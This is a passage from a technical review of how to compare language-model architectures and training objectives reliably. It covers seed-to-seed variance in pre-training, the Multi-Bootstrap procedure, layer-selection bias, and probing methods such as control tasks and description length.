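| Mamba2 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 67.3 | 67.2 |
| GLA | 56.9 | 59.7 | 67.6 | 68.0 |
| GDN | 58.0 | 59.4 | 68.0 | 68.2 |

At the smallest size, GDN leads GLA by 1.1 points without Canon layers, but GLA is slightly ahead when both models have them. This is another interaction. From the first comparison alone, one would credit GDN's lead to its more elaborate memory, but Allen-Zhu concludes that much of GDN's correction mechanism merely helps the model combine neighbouring tokens, which the Canon layer does directly. The two models' training losses also become almost identical once both have Canon layers. The cause of the transformer's gain is less clear, because the version with Canon layers also encodes word positions in only a quarter of each attention head's dimensions.

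These differences are small enough for other choices to hide them. On ten of the tests, Allen-Zhu's ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer averaged about 62.6, and the Canon version about 63.6. Nvidia's transformer of similar size had scored 60.1 with the same data and number of tokens, so using it as the baseline would have made the gain from the new architecture look like 3.5 points instead of 1. Training text matters even more, since Nvidia's own models ranged from 53.2 to 60.1 on these tests depending on the data. If only the new architecture gets a careful search for its learning rate, its apparent advantage may come from that search.

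Scale matters for a similar reason. An earlier part of the same series compared these architectures at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and most differences were smaller than the variation between seeds. With at least ten times as many tokens, every transformer with Canon layers had a higher 13-test average than every transformer without them that had the same size and token budget. The later models also learned from better text, so Allen-Zhu can't say whether the text or the number of tokens made the difference visible. Either way, the lack of clear differences in the earlier comparison did not mean that the architectures were equally good.

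An 8-billion-parameter run cost roughly $100,000, so Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with new seeds. Each model had two or three runs, and the paper reports the best one for each test, which gives only a rough idea of chance variation. The consistent advantage of Canon layers in transformers is convincing, but a gap of 0.2 or 0.3 points between GLA and GDN is too small to show which is better.

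The choice of test mattered more than any of these refinements. The recurrent models matched or beat the ordinary transformers on almost all the standard averages, but did much worse on a very simple retrieval task. Allen-Zhu gave the models the birth years of five people, mixed in unrelated Wikipedia text and asked for one of the years. Every model was right at least 99 per cent of the time without the Wikipedia text, but with 2,000 tokens of it, the best recurrent model at 8 billion parameters fell to 68.2 per cent, while both transformers stayed above 97. A common test, in which one conspicuous sentence is hidden in a long text, barely showed this weakness, and all the models scored over 99 per cent on it at 500 tokens.

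A test can also be too hard to reveal differences between architectures. When a question required combining two statements, such as one person's birth year and the fact that another was born in the same year, nearly all the models scored close to chance. Their similar scores are not evidence that they would learn the skill equally well from suitable examples.

The retrieval results agree with the location probes of Hoang and colleagues, in which recurrent models also did poorly on information from earlier in the text. Allen-Zhu measured the models' answers, not their vectors, so we don't know whether the recurrent models fail to store the birth year or fail to read it back. The existing probes can't tell us either, because they received only the last token's vector at each layer. The year could still be in the recurrent state, which a researcher would have to probe separately.

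## Repeated pre-training runs and the size of chance differences

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers trained each design only once, so they compared single checkpoints whose scores depend partly on chance. To measure directly how large a difference chance could produce, researchers can repeat the pre-training of the same design with new seeds and compare the scores.

### Why repeating the probe is not enough

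The score of one probe on one checkpoint has three parts:

score = average for the design + P + F,

where P is the chance effect of the pre-training run and F is the chance effect of training the probe (or of fine-tuning). Suppose a researcher pre-trains m models and trains k probes on each. The variance of the average score is then

σ²(P)/m + σ²(F)/(m·k).

Training more probes shrinks only the second term, so the first term stays at its full size when m is 1.

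*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax in language models, reports scores for probes retrained with three seeds on several released models. On the base version of Gemma-4 E4B, the scores ranged from 47.9 to 62.5 per cent. On the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, all three probes scored 62.5 per cent, so retraining the probe made no difference to the score on that checkpoint. Pre-training the same Llama design again could still have given a very different score.

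In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pre-trained a six-layer transformer 278 times on artificial statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities, that identified each city only by a code. They then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines connecting cities. Each fine-tuning example used four cities from the Americas or four from the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two regions. The models' final pre-training losses were within 5 per cent of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 per cent.

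For 43 randomly chosen models, each fine-tuned with ten seeds, the pre-training seed accounted for 73.6 per cent of the variance in this accuracy. A smaller test gave 89.9 per cent, but Yang and Park had picked its seven models to span the range of scores, which inflates the figure. With the total variance set to 1, σ²(P) is 0.736 and σ²(F) is 0.264. Averaging over a hundred fine-tuning runs of one pre-trained model leaves a variance of 0.739. Averaging over two pre-trained models, each fine-tuned once, leaves 0.5, so here a second pre-training run reduces the variance more than any number of extra fine-tuning runs.

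The runs also differed in their vectors. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to reproduce a good model's layer-5 vectors, their accuracy on the mixed questions rose to about 28 per cent. Training them to reproduce the good model's output probabilities left accuracy at about 7 per cent. Two models can therefore predict text about equally well and still represent it differently.

These models are tiny, and the test was meant to expose such differences, but released language models vary too. Yang and Park fine-tuned Pythia models of two sizes, ten of each, on invented facts about people and places. Models of the same size differed only in their seed. On questions that required combining two facts, accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 per cent at 160 million parameters and from 30 to 54 per cent at 410 million.

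### Initial weights and data order

Researchers can separate the effects of the starting weights and the data order by holding one fixed and varying the other. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, five times in each of three settings. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed.

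If the two sources contributed independently, changing both should have given a standard deviation of √(0.0076² + 0.0072²) = 0.0105. The observed value was lower, which fits the paper's view that a little randomness of any kind is enough to produce most of the variation. But five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the contributions could still be independent.

Other measures give similar results. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), starting weights and data order had about equal effects on accuracy for unfamiliar kinds of input, and neither affected accuracy on the familiar kind. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked how much different kinds of text contribute during training, using versions of Pythia-160M that vary only the starting weights or only the data order. The patterns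 were largely the same in every run, but changing the data order may have altered them slightly more than changing the starting weights did.

Yang and Park tested whether some starting weights are better than others regardless of data order, which would let researchers find good ones and reuse them. They took the starting weights and data orders of ten runs and trained all 100 combinations. A run's original score was almost uncorrelated with the average score of its starting weights under the other nine data orders (−0.12) and with that of its data order under the other nine sets of weights (0.02). The starting weights from the best of the ten runs averaged only 15 per cent when combined with other data orders.

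A good result therefore seems to depend on the combination of starting weights and data order, although ten runs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. When two designs are compared, giving both models the same data order does not remove chance differences caused by the order, because the same order may suit one set of starting weights and not another.

### Twenty-five copies of BERT

For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pre-trained the smaller BERT model 25 times. The runs used the same text, architecture, objective and settings, but different starting weights and different orderings of the training examples. Each run took four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. The models are now mainly of historical interest, but few later projects have repeated a full pre-training run as many times.

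Sellam and colleagues tested how much the pre-training seed matters after fine-tuning by counting how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer. The two models always had different fine-tuning seeds, and came from either the same pre-training run or different ones. The tests included SST-2, which uses film reviews; MNLI, which uses sentence pairs; and HANS, which uses sentence pairs that mislead models that rely on shared words to solve MNLI.

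| Test | Agreement, same pre-training run | Agreement, different runs |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, all pairs | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS, misleading pairs | 88.3% | 81.9% |

The pre-training seed mattered most on examples unlike those used for fine-tuning. Accuracy on the misleading pairs varied by nearly 20 points between pre-training runs. A researcher with only one checkpoint could have concluded that BERT largely avoids the shortcut or that it largely relies on it, depending on the run.

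In another experiment, Sellam and colleagues gave BERT's frozen vectors to a small classifier, which had to decide whether a pronoun referred to a person described by occupation, such as a doctor. They measured whether the classifier favoured male or female pronouns for each occupation, then calculated the correlation r between these preferences and the shares of men and women in those jobs in the United States. The classifier's accuracy was similar for all 25 models, at 62.6 per cent with a margin of 1.2 points, but r, the measure of bias, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

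Some of that range came from training the classifiers, so they trained 25 new classifiers on each of five checkpoints. The average r was 0.368 for one checkpoint and 0.571 for another, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.009), although the two models differed only in their seed. If one of them had also used a new objective, the objective would have looked responsible for the difference, even with 25 classifiers per model.

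### The Multi-Bootstrap

Chance affects a comparison of two designs in at least two ways, through the pre-training runs and through which test items the researchers happened to collect. Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both. For each design, the researcher fills in a table with one row per test item and one column per pre-training run, recording whether the model from that run got the item right. The procedure then has five steps.

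1. Draw runs at random from the columns, as many as there are, putting each back after drawing it. Some runs appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Draw test items from the rows in the same way.
3. Calculate each design's average accuracy on the drawn runs and items, and subtract one average from the other.
4. Repeat the first three steps, for example 1,000 times.
5. Sort the 1,000 differences. The 25th and the 975th are the ends of a 95 per cent interval, and the share of differences below zero is the p-value for the hypothesis that the new design is no better than the old.

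If the researcher trained several probes on each pre-trained model, the procedure averages their results within each pre-training run, so that 25 probes on one model are not counted as 25 models.

How the researcher draws the runs depends on whether the designs are paired. In a paired comparison, each run of one design has a partner from the same pre-trained checkpoint, and the procedure draws the same runs for both. This removes the luck that partners share, because

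Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If the scores of paired runs rise and fall together more closely, their covariance is larger and the estimated difference is less uncertain. In an unpaired comparison, the procedure uses the same test items for both designs but draws each design's runs separately, so it treats the covariance from the runs as zero.

To weaken gender bias, Sellam and colleagues continued to train each of the 25 BERT models on text with male and female pronouns swapped at random. The average bias correlation, r, fell from 0.423 to 0.261. Although the scores before and after this training overlapped, r fell for most of the individual models, and the paired procedure gave p = 0.001.

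They also trained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text. These have no partners among the earlier models, so the comparison is unpaired. The average r was 0.192 for the new models and 0.256 for the models with continued training, and the p-value varied with the procedure's random draws.

| Drawn at random | p-value |
|---|---|
| Runs and test items | 0.132 |
| Test items only | 0.053 |
| Runs only | 0.005 |

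The test covers only 60 occupations, and the advantage of starting from scratch might have disappeared with a different 60. Resampling only the runs, and not the occupations, would have left out this uncertainty and led to a confident claim that starting from scratch works better.

Comparisons of an encoder with an encoder-decoder, or of a transformer with Mamba, are normally unpaired because the two networks can't start from the same checkpoint. Continued pre-training experiments are easier to pair. For example, Touchent and de la Clergerie started their causal detour and their MLM baseline from the same encoder, though they would need several such encoders to use the paired method.

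When only one checkpoint of a design exists, Sellam and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the scores of the design that was pre-trained repeatedly and checking where the single score falls. Google's original BERT scored below all 25 of their models on SQuAD, a question-answering task. On SQuAD 2.0, the 95 per cent interval for the gap was 1.9 to 2.9 points. Such a result needs caution because nobody can estimate how much the original's score would have varied across pre-training runs.

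*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) shows how much the benefit of repeating training runs depends on the test. The paper compares 3-billion-parameter models with and without an initial phase of training on an artificial language of nested brackets, taking the difference within each of three seeds. The initial phase raised the average score on standard tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a test of grammatical sentences, the difference ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. One seed would have been enough to find the gain on the standard tasks, but could have shown either a gain or a loss on BLiMP.

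The mathematical guarantee behind the Multi-Bootstrap holds for large numbers of runs and test items. With few runs, the procedure tends to understate the uncertainty because it treats the observed runs as if they were the only possible ones. With five runs, the runs' contribution to the standard error is about 11 per cent too small on average.

### Ten seeds at five sizes

The MultiBERTs are all encoders of one size. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated pre-training for Pythia, a family of causal transformers. They added nine runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), for a total of 50 runs including the five originals. Each seed changed the starting weights and the order of the text. It also changed where the text was cut into training sequences, because the software shuffles the documents before joining them.

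They probed the models for seven properties, including part of speech, grammatical relations, names, sentiment and topic. The probe did not use a single layer. It received a weighted sum of a token's vectors from all layers,

h(x) = Σ α(ℓ) h(ℓ)(x),

and training set the weights α together with the linear classifier. The loss included a penalty for complicated probes, because a flexible enough probe can learn to map even random vectors to the right labels.

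Van der Wal and colleagues used these probes to calculate three measures at many points in training. Macro-F1 measures accuracy, giving rare and common labels equal weight. The codelength ratio is the length of the probe's description of the labels divided by the length for the untrained network, so values near 0 are best. The subspace angle compares the probes from two successive checkpoints of a run. It is 0 degrees if they use the same directions in the vectors and 90 if the directions are perpendicular. The team defined stability as the standard deviation of a measure across seeds.

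Each of the three measures followed much the same course in every run. Macro-F1 began to rise after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The subspace angle was largest early in training and fell to about 20 degrees by the end. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that token representations remain similar across seeds.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the measures support. The probe scores show that models trained from different seeds gain about the same amount of readable information at about the same time, but not that their vectors are alike. The subspace angle doesn't show this either, because it compares two stages of one run rather than two runs. The probe also learns its own mixture of layers, so it could score equally well on two models that encode a property at different depths.

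*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that the pattern of similarity between a model's layers was nearly the same for three seeds. Each pattern compares layers within one model, however, so it does not show whether different seeds produce similar vectors. When Touchent and de la Clergerie compared the vectors of two seeds directly, they found a divergence of 49.7 per cent. As with Mamba and Pythia, two models may contain the same information but arrange it differently.

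The models' answers to multiple-choice questions also varied more than their accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and found values of about 0.5 at the end of training on two sets of science questions. If chance agreement is 25 per cent, this means that two models gave the same answer to 62.5 per cent of the questions.

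Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, were outliers. Their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and they were the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss. The statistics of their weights began to deviate long before their scores fell, but predicting the final result reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so stopping a bad run at that point would save little training.

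If these ten seeds are typical, a single run at this size would have had a one-in-five chance of being an outlier. Outliers can also affect later studies that reuse the runs. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* used three of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, including seed 3, which behaved quite differently from the other two. The outliers also limit how far small models can stand in for large ones. Probe scores followed a very similar course at all five sizes, but nothing in the 40 smaller runs indicated that training would sometimes go wrong at the largest size.

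### Eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model

Researchers who compare architectures often train models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, because larger experiments are too expensive for most universities. To find out what such comparisons can detect, Allen-Zhu trained an ordinary Llama-style transformer of this size with eight seeds. The table gives the largest differences among these runs. FDA and SWDE require a model to find specific facts in a document.

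| Test | Difference between seeds, up to |
|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 4 points |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 3 points |
| Other tests with fixed answer choices | 1–3 points |
| FDA | 9 points |
| SWDE | 8 points |
| Other tests with written answers | 3–5 points |

Runs still varied substantially when Allen-Zhu fixed the data order and changed only the starting weights. A single run per architecture is therefore an unreliable basis for comparison, even when every architecture trains on identical batches, as in the 64-model comparison.

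Allen-Zhu concludes that only differences larger than these ranges are meaningful. That threshold is about right for comparing single runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of eight runs are on average about 2.8 standard deviations apart, and two single runs of the same design differ by more than that only about one time in twenty. The threshold is too strict for comparing averages. With eight runs of each design, a difference of about a third of the range would be enough, or 3 points on FDA instead of 9.

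Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, varied relatively little between seeds, and so did the models' ability to predict Wikipedia text. These stable measures are not enough for comparing designs, because the noisiest tests include those on which transformers and recurrent models differ most. Allen-Zhu also warns that predicting text well is an unreliable guide to what a model can do.

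### A worked example

Suppose a researcher pre-trains designs A and B five times each and trains the same part-of-speech probe on all ten models. The accuracies below are invented.

| Design | Accuracy of the five runs | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.0, 86.4, 86.9, 87.3, 87.4 | 86.8 | 0.355 |
| B | 85.5, 86.2, 86.3, 86.9, 87.1 | 86.4 | 0.400 |

The means differ by 0.4 points. The standard error of this difference is

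√(0.355/5 + 0.400/5) = √0.151 ≈ 0.39,

so the difference is about as large as its own standard error. For two groups of five, a 95 per cent interval extends about 2.31 standard errors to each side, from −0.5 to 1.3 points. The results fit a clear advantage for A, no difference at all, or a small advantage for B.

With only one run of each design, the researcher would have seen one of 25 possible pairs. A is ahead in 17 of them, B is ahead in 7, and one is a tie. The results range from A leading by 1.9 points to B leading by 1.1. The researcher would need about 19 runs of each design to reduce the standard error to 0.2, half the observed difference.

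Pairing the runs can change the conclusion. If each row of the table were a real pair, the differences between A and B would be 0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Their mean would still be 0.4, but its standard error would be only 0.07, and A's advantage would be clear. However, the table sorts each set of runs from lowest to highest, and matching two sorted lists makes the differences look consistent even when the runs are unrelated. Pairs have to be based on the experiment, such as a shared checkpoint, not on the scores.

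The calculation also treats each accuracy as exact. A finite set of test sentences adds uncertainty of its own, which the Multi-Bootstrap would include.

### What more seeds cannot remove

Averaging over seeds removes luck because luck differs from run to run. A confound is the same in every run of a design. As the number of runs grows, the average difference between two designs approaches

effect of the feature under study + effect of the confound,

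and no number of seeds separates the two terms. Suppose that every run of design A in the example had also been trained on 10 per cent more text. With 100 runs of each design and the same variances, the standard error would fall to 0.09, and a difference of 0.4 would be beyond reasonable doubt. The researcher still wouldn't know whether the design or the extra text had caused it.

When Sellam and colleagues trained 25 BERT models from scratch on text with swapped pronouns, they hid at most 20 tokens per sequence. The models with continued training had started from checkpoints trained with up to 80 hidden. Even if the difference in bias had been significant, it could have come from the masking rather than the longer exposure to swapped text. The SQuAD gap between the new models and the original BERT has a similar problem, because all 25 new models trained for twice as many steps and on long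 sequences throughout.

The same applies to Vicentino's single-run comparison, where the diffusion model would have its extra parameters again with every new seed.

Averaging over seeds also doesn't remove the effect of settings that suit one design better than another. If the learning rate is too high for one objective, all five models trained with different seeds will have the same disadvantage, and their close agreement may make the result look more trustworthy than it is. The seeds in these studies also don't change the collection of training text, so a result that depends on that collection would recur in every run. To learn whether a difference holds for other learning rates or other text, researchers have to vary those too.

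## How the probe, the layer and the test data affect the comparison

After pre-training, researchers choose which vector to probe, from which layer, with what classifier and on which sentences. Any of these choices can change which model scores higher, even with many pre-training runs of each design.

### One ranking per readout

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, probed BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT for whether a sentence's two clauses had been swapped. RoBERTa scored far below the other two when they used the sentence token's vector, but highest when they averaged the vectors of all tokens. They attribute this change to pre-training, because BERT and ALBERT had a sentence-level task that trained their sentence tokens to summarize the text, while RoBERTa had only MLM. A researcher who used the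 sentence token alone could easily have concluded that MLM by itself teaches a model less about how clauses fit together.

The readout also affects how much fine-tuning seems to add. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then probed it for swapped adjacent words. In the upper six layers, accuracy rose by 4.7 points when the probe used the sentence token, but by only 1.5 when it used the average over tokens. Much of the information was probably already in the other tokens' vectors, and fine-tuning made it available at the sentence token.

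### Where the best layer lies

In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of 25 models, none larger than 581 million parameters. Their 13 datasets covered text classification, sentence pairs, sentence similarity and multiple-choice questions. They recorded which third of the network contained the best layer for each of 617 combinations of model, dataset, readout and probe.

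| Readout | Best layer in the first third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 61.1% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| Sentence token | 11.1% | 22.1% | 66.8% |
| Last token | 33.3% | 28.0% | 38.7% |

The choice of tasks explains part of this contrast, because Batra and colleagues used the plain average only for text classification, where early layers often do well. Within that task, the average still peaked in the first third of the layers in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent for the other two readouts. This is probably because an average picks up individual words, which are easy to read in early layers and often reveal the topic, whereas the sentence token starts with the same vector in every text and needs several layers of attention to collect any information. Averaging also raised the best layer's classification accuracy by 8.3 points over the sentence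 token, a larger gap than many that researchers have attributed to objectives.

The best layer also varied with the type of model. Its median position was 17 per cent of the way through the network for encoder-decoders, 73 per cent for encoders and 92 per cent for models fine-tuned to produce sentence vectors. How early models neared their best score varied with the combination of objective and task. Models trained by MLM came within one point of their best score in the first third of their layers in 60 per cent of classification results but only 3 per cent of sentence-similarity results. Models trained to restore missing spans, such as T5, always came that close in the first third on both tasks. Batra and colleagues treat these groupings as descriptions, not as evidence of causes.

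Their median for decoders, 54 per cent, is hard to interpret because they tested decoders only on multiple-choice questions. Half of these results come from a readout labelled as the sentence token, which GPT-style models don't have. If the label refers to the first token, the causal mask prevents that vector from containing anything about the rest of the question. Yet switching to the last token raised accuracy by only 3.1 points on average. Across all models, the best layers for multiple-choice questions were spread almost evenly over the three thirds of the network, as would be expected if they were random. The decoders' probes may have learned very little, in which case the position of their best layer isn't very informative.

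### The last layer for all, or the best layer for each

Comparing every model at its last layer favours those whose final vectors happen to suit the test. Batra and colleagues' averages imply that the best layer beat the last by 12.4 points in encoder-decoders, 3.0 in encoders and 1.6 in decoders. The families were tested on different mixtures of tasks, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, a last-layer comparison could understate an encoder-decoder's best score by about nine points more than an encoder's.

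Giving each model its own best layer removes that handicap but introduces another bias, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose that all layers of a model are equally good and that each layer's score has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The expected score of the best of n layers is then

true score + σ·m(n),

where m(n) is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.63 for 12 layers and 1.95 for 24. If σ is 0.5 points, about right for an accuracy of 90 per cent on 3,600 independent test items, the best of 12 layers scores 0.81 points too high on average and the best of 24 scores 0.97 too high. The deeper model gains about 0.16 points by chance.

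In practice, neighbouring layers contain much of the same information and are tested on the same items, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. If half of the noise variance is common to all layers, the deeper model's advantage falls to 0.11 points. Real differences between layers usually reduce this advantage further. Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing each model's layer on separate development data and measuring only that layer on the test data.

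A learned mixture of all layers, like the one van der Wal and colleagues used, avoids having to choose a single layer but doesn't always improve the score. In Batra and colleagues' tests with the sentence token, a mixture averaged 0.683, compared with 0.692 for the last layer and 0.715 for the best layer.

### Several places within one layer

A researcher can probe several different vectors in each transformer layer. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested eight places in each layer, including the outputs of attention, the MLP and the normalisation steps, which rescale a vector before the next operation. They trained linear probes on averaged token vectors from nine Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives the average probe accuracy for two of these models on 24 classification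 tasks.

| Place | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the last layer | 57.6 | 58.9 |
| Output of the layer at 60% depth | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| Normalised input to the MLP at 60% depth | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| Best place for each model | 61.6 | 61.3 |

Depending on where the models are probed, the smaller one does better, the two do equally well, or the larger one does better. For eight of the nine models, the best place to probe was the normalised input to the MLP. The model computes this vector from the unnormalised one just before it, which Odonnat and colleagues also probed, so normalising can't add information. It must make the existing information easier for a linear probe to use.

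Odonnat and colleagues picked each model's best place by its test scores, and they describe the results as upper bounds. They also chose the 60 per cent depth after seeing these nine models' results on the same 24 tasks, so it must be tested on other models and tasks to find out whether it is a good general choice. Searching more places increases the selection bias. Eight places in each of 12 layers give 96 scores, and with independent noise of 0.5 points, the best would be about 1.2 points too high.

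Averaging probe scores over layers avoids relying only on the best result, but one type of probe that performs poorly can change which model ranks first. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes that predict language learners' proficiency from vectors computed by Qwen models. The 8-billion-parameter model scored higher with the best probes, but the 4-billion-parameter model scored higher on the average over all layers. One type of probe had performed unusually poorly, and excluding it put the larger model ahead on the average by 0.002.

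### Control tasks

A probe can reach high accuracy by memorising which label goes with which word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label the vector for "walk" as a verb without using the word's role in the sentence.

To measure this ability, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed. "Bank" might be an adverb wherever it occurs, and "flooded" a pronoun. Pre-training can't have taught a model these labels, so the probe has to memorise them itself. The researcher trains the same type of probe on the real labels and on the random ones, and calculates

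selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. Their results are old, but they show clearly how much the classifier matters.

| Vectors | Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
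| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random control task. When Hewitt and Liang reduced its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. In the last two rows, ELMo's second layer is barely better on accuracy than a network that never learned to combine words in context, but the control task results suggest that the probe on the untrained network relied more heavily on word identity.

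However, accuracy on the control task also depends on the model, because a probe can memorize the control labels more easily when each vector clearly identifies its word. Selectivity can therefore penalize a model for keeping word identity. Voita and colleagues found that a masked model recovers word identity in its top layers, while a causal model gradually loses it. At the last layer, the masked model could have lower selectivity than the causal model even if both encode part of speech equally well.

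*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the design of the control task. The task always gives a word the same label, whereas in real text a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. This makes the task unlike natural language, and the best way to solve it is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a method that turns probing into a prompting task scored 74.5 per cent on the control labels. This made it look like the least selective method in the study, although other tests had suggested the opposite.

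A control has to match the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a vector from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a vector's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat these controls by about 0.28 on average for vectors from a Llama model and about 0.26 for vectors from a Qwen model, a difference that position alone can't explain.

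### Description length

Another approach is to measure how difficult it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) does this by counting the bits one person would need to send the labels to another, when both already have the vectors. The fewer bits this takes, the more clearly the vectors reveal the labels.

In the version that is easiest to use, the sender splits the labels into blocks. The first block costs log₂K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels, because there is no probe yet. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. For a first block of t₁ labels, the total is

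L = t₁·log₂K − Σ log₂ p(correct label | vector, probe trained on all earlier blocks),

where the sum runs over all labels after the first block. Take 16 tokens and four possible labels. The first four labels cost 2 bits each. Suppose that a probe on model A's vectors gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 on the next four tokens and 0.9 on the last eight. The total is 8 + 4 + 1.2 = 13.2 bits. If the probe on model B's vectors is still guessing on the second block, with a probability of 0.25, but also reaches 0.9 on the last, the total is 8 + 8 + 1.2 = 17.2 bits. The two final accuracies may be equal, but the probe needs more examples to find the pattern in B's vectors.

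Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger nonlinear probe. On ELMo's fixed word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on real parts of speech (96.3 against 93.7 per cent). Description length, where lower is better, reversed this order, with 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. It was also more stable across probe seeds. Part-of-speech accuracy was higher for layer 1 with one seed and for layer 2 with another, but layer 1 had a clearly shorter description length with all five seeds.

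Selectivity and description length, the two remedies for misleading accuracy, rank the layers differently here. In Voita and Titov's results, selectivity favours layer 2 (7.9, against 5.6 for layer 1), while description length favours layer 1 (96 kilobits, against 115 for layer 2). Easily readable word identity lowers a layer's selectivity, whereas anything that helps predict the real labels shortens its description length. Description length is therefore the better measure of how easily a classifier can learn parts of speech from a model, and selectivity is more useful for finding out how much of the probe's success could come from memorised words.

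Neither measure corrects for a probe that has not trained properly, as may have happened with the probe on Li and colleagues' masked model. Such a probe gives a long description of the labels, whatever the vectors contain.

### Predicting the vectors from known features

Probe scores for different properties are not on a common scale, and properties such as word identity and part of speech are correlated. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address both problems by reversing the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe takes known features and predicts the model's vector. For "bank", the features might be a standard word vector, the label "noun", the role of subject and the position in the sentence. A linear regression uses them to predict all 768 numbers in the representation. The measure of error is

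unexplained variance = sum of squared errors / total sum of squares = 1 − R².

Shen and colleagues then remove a group of features and fit the regression again:

contribution of a group = unexplained variance without it − unexplained variance with all features.

If the word vector already accounts for everything the label "noun" would add, removing the label doesn't change the error. In BERT, removing the grammatical features increased the error, though less than removing the word vectors did. Grammar therefore explains part of BERT's vectors that these word vectors cannot.

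Shen and colleagues' clearest result on training objectives comes from wav2vec2, a speech model. An ordinary probe on the model's best layers identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent. Yet features describing the sounds contributed more to the vectors than the speaker's identity did. After the model was fine-tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still detect speech sounds in the top layers, but the sound features contributed almost nothing there. When speaker identity was left out of the regression, it explained almost none of the variance. Training on a new task can therefore greatly reduce a property's share of the representation even though a probe can still detect it.

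These contributions depend on which features the researcher includes and how detailed they are. The regression is also linear and gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most, so a property encoded in a low-variance direction will contribute little, even if the model relies on it. Like ordinary probes, the method doesn't test whether the model uses the information.

### Which sentences end up in the test set

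Researchers usually divide a labelled dataset once, train on one part and test on the other. A different division would give a different score. If they repeat the process with K random divisions, the variance of the average score is

σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K,

where σ² is the variance for a single division and τ is the covariance between two divisions, which overlap because they come from the same dataset. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, cite an older approximation that sets τ to σ² times the share of data used for testing. With a share of 20 per cent, five divisions reduce the variance to 0.36σ² and twenty reduce it to 0.24σ², so there seems to be little reason to continue beyond five.

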